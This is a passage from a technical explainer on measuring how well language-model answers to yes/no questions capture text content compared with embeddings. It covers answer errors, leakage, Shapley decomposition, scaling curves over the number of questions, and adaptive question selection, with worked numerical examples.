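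*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares a concept bottleneck model's scores for images with the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an embedding as many features, only a few of which are active for any input. For one image network on the CUB bird photographs, the autoencoder's features predicted the concept scores with an R² of 0.96, but an untrained autoencoder with random weights reached 0.85. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the two values were 0.71 and 0.32. A high R² can thus come from having many features, and a random control is needed to show how much of it does.

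### Concept frustration

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions between named concepts and features that an autoencoder discovers. One of their tests uses positive and negative sentiment in news headlines as the named concepts. The two are inversely related, but both rise with the intensity of the sentiment, which the model wasn't taught. A discovered feature that is similar to both concepts conflicts with their inverse relation.

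For two concepts r and l and a feature j, there is *frustration* if

sign(similarity of r and l) ≠ sign(similarity of r and j × similarity of l and j).

Two concepts are frustrated when their similarity with each other has the opposite sign to the product of their similarities with a feature. The size of the frustration is the absolute value of that product, for the feature where this is largest. Suppose the concepts have a similarity of −0.4 with each other, and a feature has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 with them. The product is +0.30, which has the opposite sign to −0.4, so the frustration is 0.30. If the feature's similarities were 0.6 and −0.5, the product would be −0.30 and there would be no frustration.

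These similarities are between directions in the embedding, not between texts. Parisini and colleagues also weight each direction by how strongly an opaque model's prediction changes along it, so their measure requires a target. They trained one model with two concepts and another with the third added, and measured frustration between the first two:

| Task | Frustration, 2 concepts | Frustration, 3 concepts | Accuracy, 2 concepts | Accuracy, 3 concepts |
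|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic headlines | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gulls or terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

The drop in frustration has a p-value of 0.0488 in both tasks, but an unweighted version of the measure showed no difference. The gains in accuracy look large but are not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.058 and 0.097. Even the drop in frustration is weak evidence, because each test compares ten splits of the data whose training sets largely overlap. For the headlines, the typical difference between the models was only 0.003, so a few splits must account for most of the average.

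In 600 simulated datasets, models limited to the known concepts averaged 69.9 per cent accuracy when the missing concepts contradicted the known ones and 71.8 per cent when they were consistent. Opaque models reached about 94 per cent in both cases. Contradiction therefore explains about 2 points of the 24-point gap.

The weighted measure also cannot detect missing concepts when the model is linear. A linear model's prediction changes along only one direction, so every weighted similarity is 1 or −1. If two concepts point opposite ways along that direction, any feature has similarity 1 with one and −1 with the other, so the signs are always consistent. Frustration is then zero no matter which concepts are missing. In the simulations, the ideal predictor also depends on a single direction, so the nonzero scores must come from imperfections in the trained networks.

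Frustration could help identify a question to add to a set, but it doesn't measure how much information the set misses. In the eight hospital notes, living alone is unrelated to age and diabetes, so the unweighted frustration is zero even though the answers miss a full bit about who lives alone.

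## Separating missing questions from wrong answers

In the eight hospital notes, we can't tell from the answers who lives alone because the question set doesn't cover it. The same would be true if the set included the question but the answerer guessed. To close a predictive gap, we need to know how much of it comes from missing questions and how much from wrong answers.

### How random errors weaken an answer

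Suppose half of all texts deserve a "yes" to a question, and the answerer flips each correct answer with probability e, whatever the text says. We code the correct answer a as 1 or −1. The given answer is a with probability 1 − e and −a with probability e, so its average is

(1 − e) × a − e × a = (1 − 2e) × a.

Its variance is still 1, so its correlation with any target is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With an error rate e of 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.24.

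Benara and colleagues' distilled model gives the same answer as the language model it copies in 88.5 per cent of cases. Sun and colleagues report 96 per cent for their classifiers. If the mismatches were random errors on balanced questions, they would multiply a single question's correlation by 0.77 and 0.92 respectively. We can correct the correlation by dividing by this factor, so a measured 0.23 with a factor of 0.77 implies about 0.30 for error-free answers.

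The damage is worse when "yes" is rare. Let p be the share of texts that deserve a "yes" and q the share that get one. Let s be the share of deserved "yes" answers that the answerer gets right, and t the same for "no". The factor is then

(s + t − 1) × √(p(1 − p) ÷ (q(1 − q))).

If the correct answer is "yes" for 5 per cent of texts, and the answerer is right 96 per cent of the time whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", it will answer "yes" for 8.6 per cent of them. Almost half of those answers are wrong, and the factor is 0.72 instead of 0.92. An answerer that always says "no" would be right 95 per cent of the time but provide no information. Sun and colleagues design their questions so that the answer is "no" for most texts, so 0.92 is probably too high for their questions.

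### Which errors average out

A factor of 0.77 would lower a correlation by 23 per cent, but Benara and colleagues' brain-prediction score fell only from 0.114 to 0.111 when they switched to the distilled model. They attribute this to each prediction using many questions and many ten-word snippets, which dilutes individual errors. If several questions have the same correct answer and independent errors, each with a factor of 0.77, their answers correlate with each other at 0.77² = 0.59. Their average then correlates with the correct answer at 0.94 for five questions and 0.97 for ten, calculated as the square root of the noise ceiling for averaged ratings. Real questions overlap only partly, so they gain less. The only question on a subject gains nothing from the others, although averaging over neighbouring snippets can still help it.

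Averaging the answers to reworded questions doesn't remove errors that have a common cause. Benara and colleagues found an example with the question "Is the input about math research?". The texts whose correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and notation. The language models answered "yes" to most of them, and their accuracy was close to chance. Ten rewordings of the question would probably all produce the same mistake. If every version measures whether a text contains mathematical notation, and that correlates at 0.5 with being about math research, then the average of any number of versions can't correlate with the correct answer above 0.5.

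Systematic errors don't always lower the predictive score. If the errors depend on notation and the target happens to as well, the wrong answers predict the target better than the correct ones would. A good score is therefore not evidence that the answers are true.

How much errors matter also depends on the task. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) added noise to the labels from which image models learn their concepts. With 30 per cent noise, accuracy dropped by 51 per cent on the CUB bird photographs but by only 9.4 per cent on the AwA2 animals. Even 10 per cent noise caused a 16.6 per cent drop on CUB. One likely reason is that many of CUB's 200 species differ in only a few features, so one wrong feature can make a bird match another species. These errors were in the training labels, so the results don't show how much accuracy would drop if the same share of answers to already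 written questions were wrong.

### Crossing question sets with answerers

To divide a gap between questions and answers, we can score a small and a large question set, each with a weak and a strong answerer. Suppose the embedding scores 0.80 and the four combinations score as follows:

| | Weak answerer | Strong answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Small question set | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Large question set | 0.68 | 0.74 |

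The gap for the small set and weak answerer is 0.20. Improving both raises the score to 0.74, but the credit for each improvement depends on which comes first:

| | Credit to questions | Credit to answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions first | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Answers first | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.095 | 0.045 |

Neither order is more correct, so we average the two. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. Missing questions account for 0.095 of the gap and wrong answers for 0.045, and 0.06 remains.

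The strong answerer raises the score by 0.03 on the small set and 0.06 on the large one, possibly because the large set contains more detailed questions, which the weak answerer often gets wrong. The averages don't show this difference, so it's best to publish all four scores with them.

The strong answerer still makes mistakes, the large set may still lack useful questions, and the predictor may be unable to combine the answers properly, so the remaining 0.06 can't be attributed to content that no question can capture.

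The comparison is fair only if the large set includes the small one and both answerers read the same text and return the same kind of answer. We also need to refit the predictor for each combination, because the best weights for noisy answers are too small for accurate ones. Differences of a few hundredths can arise by chance, so both shares need confidence intervals from resampled test texts.

Benara and colleagues' appendix contains a comparison of this kind, with three question sets and four answerers. These are the average correlations with brain responses for the smallest and largest sets, with the weakest answerer and the best one:

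| | Mistral 7B | Average of several models and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 376 questions | 0.104 | 0.111 |
| 674 questions | 0.105 | 0.116 |

By the same calculation, the extra questions account for 0.003 of the increase from 0.104 to 0.116, and the better answerer for 0.009. All these scores use eight delays, and with that setting the 674 questions already beat every LLaMA layer, so no gap to the embedding remains. Averaging several yes/no answers gives graded values, which can improve predictions even when no more answers are correct, so we can't attribute all of the 0.009 to more correct answers. The differences are also tiny and come from only three listeners. In the first listener, going from 518 to 674 questions lowered the averaged answerer's score from 0.089 to 0.084.

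Tang and colleagues' retrieval scores for their medical question set, QIME, form a similar table, but its two columns differ in more than accuracy:

| | Answered by classifiers | Matched to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ontology | 30.94 | 37.69 |
| With the ontology | 32.15 | 41.10 |

The calculation attributes 2.31 points to the questions and 7.85 to the matching, which leaves a gap of 8.27 points to the opaque MedEmbed. A 1 from matching doesn't mean "yes", so the 7.85 points don't show that wrong answers lowered the classifiers' scores.

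### Checking the answers themselves

The simplest check is to collect two sets of answers to the same questions. If their errors are independent and equally common,

factor = √(correlation between the two sets of answers).

For a balanced question, 80 per cent agreement means a correlation of 0.60 and a factor of 0.77. This check does not detect mistakes that a model repeats. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the correlation is 1 however often it is wrong. Using different wordings or different models helps, but any errors they share still make the estimated factor too high.

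Only a comparison with careful human answers can reveal shared errors. A random sample is inefficient when "yes" is rare. In the earlier example, 200 random answers would include only about 17 "yes" answers, which contain most of the errors. Checking equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, then weighting the results by how common each answer is, works better. With 200 independent judgements and an accuracy of about 90 per cent, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points.

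Some apparent errors are faults in the question. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) sorts language models' replies to yes/no questions into "yes", "no", "none", "depends" and "unclear", and notes that its accuracy score always penalises ambiguous questions. One of Sun and colleagues' examples is ambiguous. Their model answers "yes" to "Is the research aimed at understanding or treating neurological conditions?" for a study of cocoa and cognitive function in elderly people, but whether that is right depends on whether ordinary ageing counts as a neurological condition. If two human judges disagree about such a case, the remedy is to rewrite the question, since even a stronger model could not determine which reading was intended.

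The threshold for a "yes" also affects accuracy. Oda and colleagues got their best scores on similarity, clustering and retrieval with a threshold of about 0.3, so a text can get a "yes" even when the classifier gives "no" a higher probability. They warn that if the threshold is too low, people may disagree with some of the model's "yes" answers. Choosing the threshold by predictive score alone can therefore make the answers less accurate.

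We can also drop the least reliable questions, with reliability estimated on the training texts, and refit the predictor. If the held-out score rises, those questions were mostly adding noise. If it falls, they were useful despite their errors, and better answers to them might help more. Any smaller set may score differently, so we should compare the result with dropping the same number of questions at random.

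### How accurate the answerers are

Benara and colleagues tested the language models that answer their questions on 54 datasets, each with one yes/no question and known labels. The questions include whether a text contains irony, supports abortion or describes a situation where people need shelter. Benara and colleagues describe the average accuracy as fairly high, with poor results on some datasets, such as the one on mathematics research. The strongest model, which they call GPT-3.5 in one sentence and GPT-4 in the next, was only slightly better than the small open models.

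This test was probably harder than the brain study, which used ten-word story snippets and simpler questions. The texts in this test average more than 50 words, and some have over 1,000. But a ten-word snippet may leave out context needed to answer correctly. We therefore can't infer from this test how many of the answers about the stories were correct.

All these question-answering models date from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no comparable test of models from 2025 or 2026. Neither Oda and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report how often their answers are correct. Today's best models probably make fewer outright mistakes, but researchers don't necessarily use them for large question sets. For example, Oda and colleagues' 2026 classifiers were trained on answers from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024.

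The two match rates, 88.5 and 96 per cent, measure agreement with a language model rather than accuracy, so they don't fill this gap. If GPT-4o-mini is right 90 per cent of the time and a classifier agrees with it 96 per cent of the time, the classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 86 per cent, if GPT-4o-mini is right in every disagreement, to 94 per cent, if it is wrong in every one. The classifier can therefore be more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, and if the two agreed perfectly, it would repeat all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

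### Graded answers and leakage

Replacing yes/no answers with probabilities often improves prediction. In Benara and colleagues' study, the distilled model's score rose from 0.111 to 0.113. The whole increase came from the third listener, whose score rose from 0.132 to 0.142. The first listener's score fell slightly.

Probabilities can help by reducing noise, even when they carry no content beyond what the questions name. Suppose an answerer gives a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for half the texts and almost exactly 0.5 for the rest, and these probabilities are accurate. After rounding, 10 per cent of the answers in the first half and 50 per cent in the second are wrong. The rounded answers correlate with the correct ones at 0.40, but the probabilities correlate at 0.57 because they let a predictor give less weight to the uncertain cases.

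The other way is *leakage*, when a score carries information beyond the answer to its question. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms. In *task leakage*, a concept's score contains more information about the target than the true concept does. In *inter-concept leakage*, the extra information is about another concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates both with a target that is "yes" when at least one of two concepts is present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the first concept's score became a strong predictor of both the target and the second concept.

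The same paper argues that models with yes/no concepts can't leak by definition, because the concepts are learned separately from the task and then rounded. This claim is too strong under Makonnen and colleagues' definition of leakage, which is any information about the target beyond what the correct answers contain. Suppose an answerer wrongly says "yes" to "Does the patient live alone?" whenever a note mentions a fall. If falls predict readmission, the wrong answers predict it too. Rounding limits each answer to one bit, but that bit can still carry information unrelated to the question.

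*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage with properties that the concepts leave out. If N is such a property, C the true concepts and S the scores, the measure is

leakage = I(N;S|C) ÷ H(N).

The researchers estimate the numerator as the difference between two log losses, as they do for missing information. If N has an entropy of 2 bits, and the loss is 1.5 bits with the concepts alone and 1.0 bits with the scores added, the scores remove another 0.5 bits, or a quarter of the original uncertainty.

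The table shows their results for a standard concept bottleneck model, which predicts the target from graded scores, and the accuracy of a model that first rounds the scores to yes or no. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Concepts predicted correctly | Leakage | Accuracy, graded scores | Accuracy, yes/no |
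|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100 | 28.1 | 99.9 | 24.2 |
| Shapes3D | 100 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 68.9 |
| CUB | 96.3 | 3.8 | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| AwA2 | 98.1 | 1.4 | 91.1 | 89.9 |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the models predict every concept correctly, so the 70 to 76 point advantage of graded scores must come from content that the concepts don't name. On CIFAR-10, about 15 per cent of the concept predictions are wrong, so the 5-point advantage could come from unnamed content or from graded scores reducing the effect of those errors.

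Training on the target encourages this kind of leakage, and most question sets avoid it because their answerers never see the target. But the scores in the study also contained information about properties irrelevant to the target. Knowing the scores reduced uncertainty about one such property by 7.4 per cent on MPI3D and 20.6 per cent on Shapes3D. A language model's probabilities could similarly vary with a text's length or style, even if the model was never trained on the target.

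### Telling the two effects apart

If graded answers only reduce noise, they should add nothing once the correct answers are known. We can test this on texts for which people have carefully answered every question. Suppose we fit four predictors and get one of these two patterns of held-out log loss, in bits:

| Inputs | Noise reduction only | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The answerer's yes/no answers | 0.70 | 0.70 |
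| The answerer's probabilities | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Careful human answers | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Human answers and probabilities | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The probabilities improve on the yes/no answers by 0.06 bits in both cases. They add nothing to the human answers in the first case, but in the second they add 0.05 bits that the correct answers don't contain. Those 0.05 bits may still be information about the named property, since a probability for "Is the writer angry?" may reflect *how* angry the writer is. If people rate the degree of anger instead of answering yes or no, information about degree no longer counts as leakage.

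The test requires 17,500 human judgements for 35 questions about 500 texts. A check that takes less work uses questions whose correct answer is "no" for every text, such as "Does the text describe a volcano?" for a set of hospital notes that never mention one. Because the correct answers are all the same, they can't predict anything. If the probabilities still predict readmission on held-out notes, they must contain information other than the answer. This would show that leakage is possible with this answerer, but not how much there is in the real questions. The probabilities for the always-"no" questions may all be close to zero, and standardising them would magnify differences that would hardly matter in the original predictor.

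## How accuracy grows with the number of questions

Scoring a small and a large question set shows whether the extra questions help, but not whether the gap to the embedding would close if the list kept growing. To see that, we can plot the held-out score against the number of questions, m. The curve's shape depends on which m questions we use at each point.

### Three ways to draw the curve

The simplest curve uses *random subsets*. For each subset size m, we draw perhaps 20 random subsets of the full list, refit the predictor on each and average the held-out scores. *Greedy selection* starts with no questions and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the score most. A *sparse regression path* starts with a penalty strong enough to set nearly all weights to zero, then gradually weakens it so that more questions enter. Benara and colleagues did this using elastic net with 20 penalty strengths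 between 0.001 and 1, and fitted a ridge regression to the questions that remained.

Suppose ten of 100 questions each explain 3 per cent of the target's variance, the other 90 explain nothing, and no two questions overlap. With plenty of training data, the average R² is:

| Questions | Random subsets | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

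The greedy curve is flat after ten questions because greedy selection has already picked the good ones. The random curve is still rising steadily. If another 100 questions from the same source were equally good and covered new content, R² would reach 0.60. The random curve therefore better indicates what more questions of the same kind would add. A greedy curve or a sparse path is useful for showing how short a list can be.

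We must select questions using only the training texts. Even if none of 600 questions is related to the target, the best of them will have a correlation of about 0.3 with it on 100 test texts by chance. If we chose questions using those test texts, accuracy would appear to rise with the number of questions even though none of them is predictive. With cross-validation, we need to repeat the selection in every fold.

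### Questions that only work in pairs

Suppose customers complain a second time exactly when they asked for a refund and got a replacement, or asked for a replacement and got a refund. The list of questions includes "Did the customer ask for a refund?" and "Did the company give a refund?". If all four combinations of answers are equally common, knowing either answer alone leaves the chance of a second complaint at 50 per cent, but the two answers together determine whether the customer complains again.

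Adding either question alone gives no benefit, so greedy selection may never reach the pair. A random subset of 35 questions from a list of 606 contains both only 0.3 per cent of the time, and a subset of 300 does so 24 per cent of the time. The curve for random subsets can therefore stay low until the subsets are large, and then rise. *Backward elimination* avoids the problem by starting with the full list and repeatedly removing the question that matters least. Removing either refund question would lose a full bit, so both stay. But this method requires a predictor that can combine answers, and enough training texts to fit it on the full list.

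A linear predictor can't combine answers in this way, but it can still gain far more from two questions together than from either one alone. Suppose the refund answers agree for 95 per cent of customers, and the target is the first answer minus the second. Each answer alone explains 5 per cent of the target's variance, and together they explain all of it. Because the two questions are worded alike, a filter that removes near-duplicates, such as the one Sun and colleagues use, might delete one of them.

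### The measured curves

For the third listener in the brain study, Benara and colleagues report a test correlation of 0.122 with only 29 of their 674 questions, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000, which has 985 word features. The full list reaches 0.136 in their main results, so 4 per cent of the questions give about 90 per cent of the score. Because elastic net favours the most useful questions, this is good evidence that a short list can work, but it doesn't show that new questions would add nothing. The result also comes from a single listener, whose responses are the easiest to predict.

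Adding questions can lower a score if they aren't weighted by relevance. In a small clustering test, the same team had GPT-4 write 25 questions for each of four text collections, including film reviews and financial news, and first used all 100 questions on every collection. They then had GPT-4 pick the questions relevant to each collection, leaving about 26 on average. The clustering score, which is the average distance between texts of different classes minus the average distance between texts of the same class, doubled from 0.095 to 0.191. Most of the discarded questions had probably been written for the other collections.

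Sun and colleagues found that CQG-MBQA's similarity score levels off at around 3,000 questions. They measured this by shortening the full vector of 9,614 answers, and don't mention repeating the test with other subsets.

The later questions may still be useful despite this plateau. Cosine similarity depends on the number of questions that get a "yes" for both texts. Suppose two texts share a "yes" on 5 per cent of all the questions the method could write. In a random sample of 100 questions, the shared count is 5, give or take 2.2, an error of 44 per cent. The error falls to 8 per cent with 3,000 questions and 4 per cent with 9,614. Beyond 3,000 questions, the similarity hardly changes, because new questions only make the estimate of the same average more precise. A predictor that gives each question its own weight could still benefit from the later questions.

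Oda and colleagues provide curves for three tasks. Their hierarchy has about four times as many questions at each level as at the one above:

| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| AnglE (embedding) | – | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

From the third level to the fourth, similarity gains 0.5 points, clustering gains 1.1, and retrieval gains 4.3. All six retrieval datasets improve, with MS MARCO up by almost 8 points. This fits the earlier explanation that retrieval needs more detail. The paper's conclusion that performance improves only slightly at this step is true of similarity and roughly true of clustering, but not of retrieval.

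### Broad and specific questions

The deeper levels have more questions, and those questions are more specific, so the table can't show which change raised the scores. To separate the two effects, Oda and colleagues drew random samples of questions from the deeper levels, matched in size to the shallower levels, and averaged the similarity scores over five draws. Broad and specific questions did about equally well when a probability of 0.3 was enough for a "yes", but the broader questions tended to do better when a "yes" required 0.7, especially in short lists.

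This is probably because specific questions rarely get a "yes" under a strict threshold. If each of 100 independent questions gets a "yes" for 1 per cent of texts, 37 per cent of texts get no "yes" and are therefore indistinguishable from each other. If each question gets a "yes" for 10 per cent of texts, almost every text gets at least one.

A broad question can remain useful in a list of specific ones. A "yes" to "Is it about dolphins?" implies a "yes" to "Is it about animals?", but most answers to specific questions are "no", which leaves the broader question open. For many pairs of levels, a language model judged that more than 67 per cent of the specific questions imply the general question linked to them. Oda and colleagues score each level separately, so a list that mixes broad and specific questions might do better than a list of the same length with only one kind.

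### Extrapolating the curve

To estimate where a curve is heading, we can fit a formula with a limit. Suppose the scores are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75 with 100, 400 and 1,600 questions. They fit

score = 0.80 − 2 ÷ √m

exactly, since the second term is 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. As m grows, the score approaches 0.80. If the embedding scores 0.86, it stays 0.06 ahead however many questions we add.

When the number of questions quadruples at every step, there is a shortcut. The gains here are 0.10 and 0.05, so each gain is r = 0.5 times the one before. If this continues, the remaining gains add up to

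last gain × r ÷ (1 − r) = 0.05 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.05,

which again gives a limit of 0.80. This shortcut corresponds to the more general formula a − b ÷ mᶜ, where the data determine the exponent c as well as a and b.

Three points are weak support for such a limit. The general formula has three unknowns, so it will fit any three points with shrinking gains, and nothing is left over to check it. Small errors also matter a lot:

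| Score with 1,600 questions | r | Limit | Gap to an embedding at 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

If the score is accuracy on 1,000 test texts, its standard error is about 0.014, which is larger than the difference between neighbouring rows. The three points share part of that error because they use the same texts, but the rest is enough to make the limit very uncertain.

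The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. The formula

score = 0.846 − 5.21 ÷ (ln m)²

also matches all three scores to within 0.001, but its limit is 0.846, which leaves a gap of only 0.014. Even with 10,000 questions, the two formulas would predict 0.780 and 0.785, so a much longer list might not tell us which is right.

It helps to measure the score at eight or ten list sizes, with repeated random subsets at each. We can then fit several formulas to the smaller sizes and check which ones predict the score at the largest. We should report the limits from all the formulas that pass as a range, along with the gap measured at the largest size, which doesn't depend on any formula.

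Applying the shortcut to the three levels of Oda and colleagues gives these estimates:

| Task | r | Limit | Gap to AnglE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.11 | 79.3 | 6.6 |
| Clustering | 0.26 | 38.4 | 3.7 |
| Retrieval | 0.41 | 34.6 | 21.6 |

These limits are also based on three points, and the questions become more specific from one level to the next. But even moderate errors in the limits would leave a large retrieval gap. If the last retrieval score were one point higher, the limit would rise to 38, still 18 points below the embedding. More questions of this kind, used with cosine similarity, seem unlikely to close the gap.

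### What a plateau depends on

A plateau in accuracy shows that more questions *from the same source* have stopped helping, given the current answerer and amount of training data. Changing the source, the answerer or the amount of data can move the plateau, so it is not necessarily the limit of what yes/no questions can express.

Accuracy also depends heavily on where the questions come from. Sun and colleagues compared CQG-MBQA with a larger question set, which scored 12 points lower on similarity. If the larger set's curve had levelled off, its plateau would have been far below what other questions achieve. Duplicates may explain part of the difference, because they allowed a cosine similarity of up to 0.925 between questions in the larger set and only 0.8 in CQG-MBQA. Noise in the answers can also flatten a curve.

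The amount of training data matters whenever we fit weights. For a regression without a penalty, the held-out error is roughly

σ² × (n − 1) ÷ (n − m − 1),

where n is the number of training texts and σ² is the share of the variance that m questions would leave unexplained with unlimited data. (The formula is exact for normally distributed inputs, which yes/no answers only approximate.) If the R² attainable with unlimited data follows 0.80 − 2 ÷ √m, then the expected scores are:

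| Questions | Unlimited data | 20,000 texts | 2,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 0.73 | −0.25 |

With only 2,000 texts, there is too little data to fit more than a few hundred questions, so accuracy collapses beyond that point. This wrongly suggests that a few hundred questions are enough and that more do harm. Ridge regression would prevent the collapse, but accuracy could still level off too low.

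We can test each of these explanations separately:

1. **A new source.** Write extra questions with a different method or language model, add them to the list and refit. As a control, add the same number of new questions from the old source. If only the new source raises the score, the plateau belonged to the old one.
2. **Questions written from errors.** Add questions about the training texts with the largest cross-validated errors, using the loop that Benara and colleagues proposed but didn't test, and refit. Some large errors are just noise in the target, so the control should use questions written from randomly chosen texts.
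3. **More training data.** Draw the curve with a quarter, half and all of the training texts. If the plateau rises each time, data are the limit. The embedding needs refitting at each size too, because the gap can change with the amount of data, as it did when Singh and colleagues used only five stories.

If the score stays flat in all three tests and a better answerer doesn't help, it becomes more plausible that the remaining gap comes from content that short questions can't express.

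### Choosing questions for each text

So far, every text has received the same questions. *Information Pursuit*, which Geman and Jedynak introduced in 1996, chooses them separately for each text, much as a doctor decides what to ask next. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, use it with a fixed list of readable questions:

1. Ask the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with the target. This first question is the same for every text.
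2. Given the answers so far, ask the question with the highest remaining mutual information.
3. Repeat until one label has a probability of at least 1 − ε, such as 95 per cent, and stays there for a set number of further questions.
4. Predict the most probable label.

Suppose there are 16 equally common labels, and each question splits the remaining labels in half. Every text gets the same first question, but each later question depends on the earlier answers. The list needs up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 questions, but each text gets only four.

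Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the average number of questions is at most one more than the entropy of the label, if the text determines the label and the list contains every way of dividing the labels into two groups. Readable lists need far more questions. For 32 equally common news topics, the bound would be six questions, but on a collection of HuffPost news texts, the method asked about 199 on average before it identified the topic.

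Information Pursuit also handles pairs like the two refund questions poorly. At the start, neither question has any mutual information with the target, so the method has no basis for selecting either. Finding the best strategy is computationally intractable in general, and there is no general guarantee of how close the greedy rule comes to it.

Estimating the mutual information is difficult too. Counting the training texts that match the answers so far would soon fail, because each evenly split answer would halve their number and 100,000 texts would run out after about 17 answers. The 2022 method therefore trains a model of how all the answers and labels occur together. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) says this takes too much computation for high-dimensional data such as images, and *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit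 for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes it as hard to scale. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues avoid training such a model in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (2023). They instead train a question-chooser and a classifier together to minimise log loss. They prove that the ideal solution asks the same questions as Information Pursuit, and report much shorter question sequences than with reinforcement learning, the usual method for learning a series of decisions.

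Adaptive questioning reduces the number of questions asked per text, but it doesn't add information to the question list. The 2022 method assumes that the list is *sufficient*, meaning that two texts with identical answers to every question have the same label probabilities. If the embedding contains information about the label that the answers lack, the list isn't sufficient, and asking the questions in a better order can't fix that. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe their method's accuracy as competitive with opaque models, but those models receive features from the same question set, so the comparison doesn't measure what the questions miss.

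*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) also lets a language model write questions as needed, which could in principle raise accuracy past the plateau of a fixed list. But different texts then get different questions, so we can no longer compare their answer vectors directly.

How much computation adaptive questioning saves depends on what answers the questions. Classifiers on a frozen embedding need little more computation to answer thousands of questions than a few, so adaptive questioning mainly reduces the number of answers to read. It saves more computation when a language model answers one question per call, but batching can remove that advantage. With 20 questions per prompt, a fixed list of 674 questions takes 34 calls, while an adaptive sequence of 40 questions takes 40 calls, each of which has to wait for the previous answer.

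## Finding out what kind of content is missing

When new questions stop raising the score but the embedding still predicts better, we can look at the texts where the embedding helps most and write questions about them:

1. Fit the answers-only model and the joint model on part of the training texts, and use both to predict the rest. Rotate until every text has two predictions.
2. For each text, subtract the joint model's loss from the answers-only model's loss.
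3. From the texts with the largest improvements, make one group where the embedding raised the prediction and one where it lowered it.
4. Have a person or a language model describe how the groups differ, and turn each description into a yes/no question.
5. Answer the new questions for all texts, refit both models, and measure on held-out texts how much the embedding still adds.
6. Repeat until new questions stop helping.

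This procedure leaves out most texts whose labels are merely noisy, because neither the questions nor the embedding can predict noise. The loop proposed by Benara and colleagues doesn't filter out these texts, because it starts from the largest errors.

The third step compares two groups because the texts whose predictions improve most may have nothing in common. For example, if the questions miss whether a patient lives alone, the embedding raises the predicted risk of readmission for some patients and lowers it for others, and only comparing the two groups shows why. The groups should also have similar predictions from the answers-only model, because otherwise the description of how they differ may just repeat an existing question.

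For the fifth step, suppose the held-out log loss is 0.70 bits with the answers alone and 0.62 with the embedding added. After a round of new questions, these losses fall to 0.66 and 0.61. The loss from the answers alone has fallen by 0.04 bits, but the embedding's contribution has fallen by only 0.03, from 0.08 to 0.05. The new questions closed 38 per cent of the original gap, and the other 0.01 bits of improvement came from information that the embedding didn't provide either. For a numerical target, the drop in the embedding's unique variance serves the same purpose.

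*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) automates something similar for tables of data. A language model reads the examples that a simple model predicts worst, explains in words what the simple model gets wrong, and then writes a correction as a line of code.

An explanation can sound convincing but be wrong, so it needs its own test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) tells the language model to describe a feature precisely enough for a reader to predict which new texts will activate it. We can test this by having a second judge use the description to make those predictions for texts the first model never saw. Asking for the description several times also helps. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) reports that this makes a language model's descriptions of writing style more reliable. As with any selection of questions,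 the final measurement needs texts that were not used in any round.

### Three reasons why a gap survives

If the gap is still there after several rounds, the content may resist questions, but a missing question or wrong answers could still be the cause. Each cause responds differently to new questions. Suppose we want to predict how far readers trust a product review:

| Why the gap remains | Example | New question, usual answerer | New question, careful answers | Longer description |
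|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | "Does the reviewer admit a drawback?" | Closes it | Closes it | Not needed |
| The answers are unreliable | "Are there exactly two exclamation marks?" | Barely helps | Closes it | Not needed |
| Only a very long question could state it | A mixture of 100 word habits | Barely helps | Barely helps | Closes it gradually |

Careful answers can come from people or, for anything countable, from a program.

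*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) helps isolate the effect of unreliable answers by predicting which of two replies wins a comparison using all the named features, only those that can be scored reliably, or an opaque embedding. If the reliable features alone predict as well as the full set, the unreliable ones were contributing little. The test has 800 held-out pairs, so an accuracy of 65 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points.

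### Exact words, names and numbers

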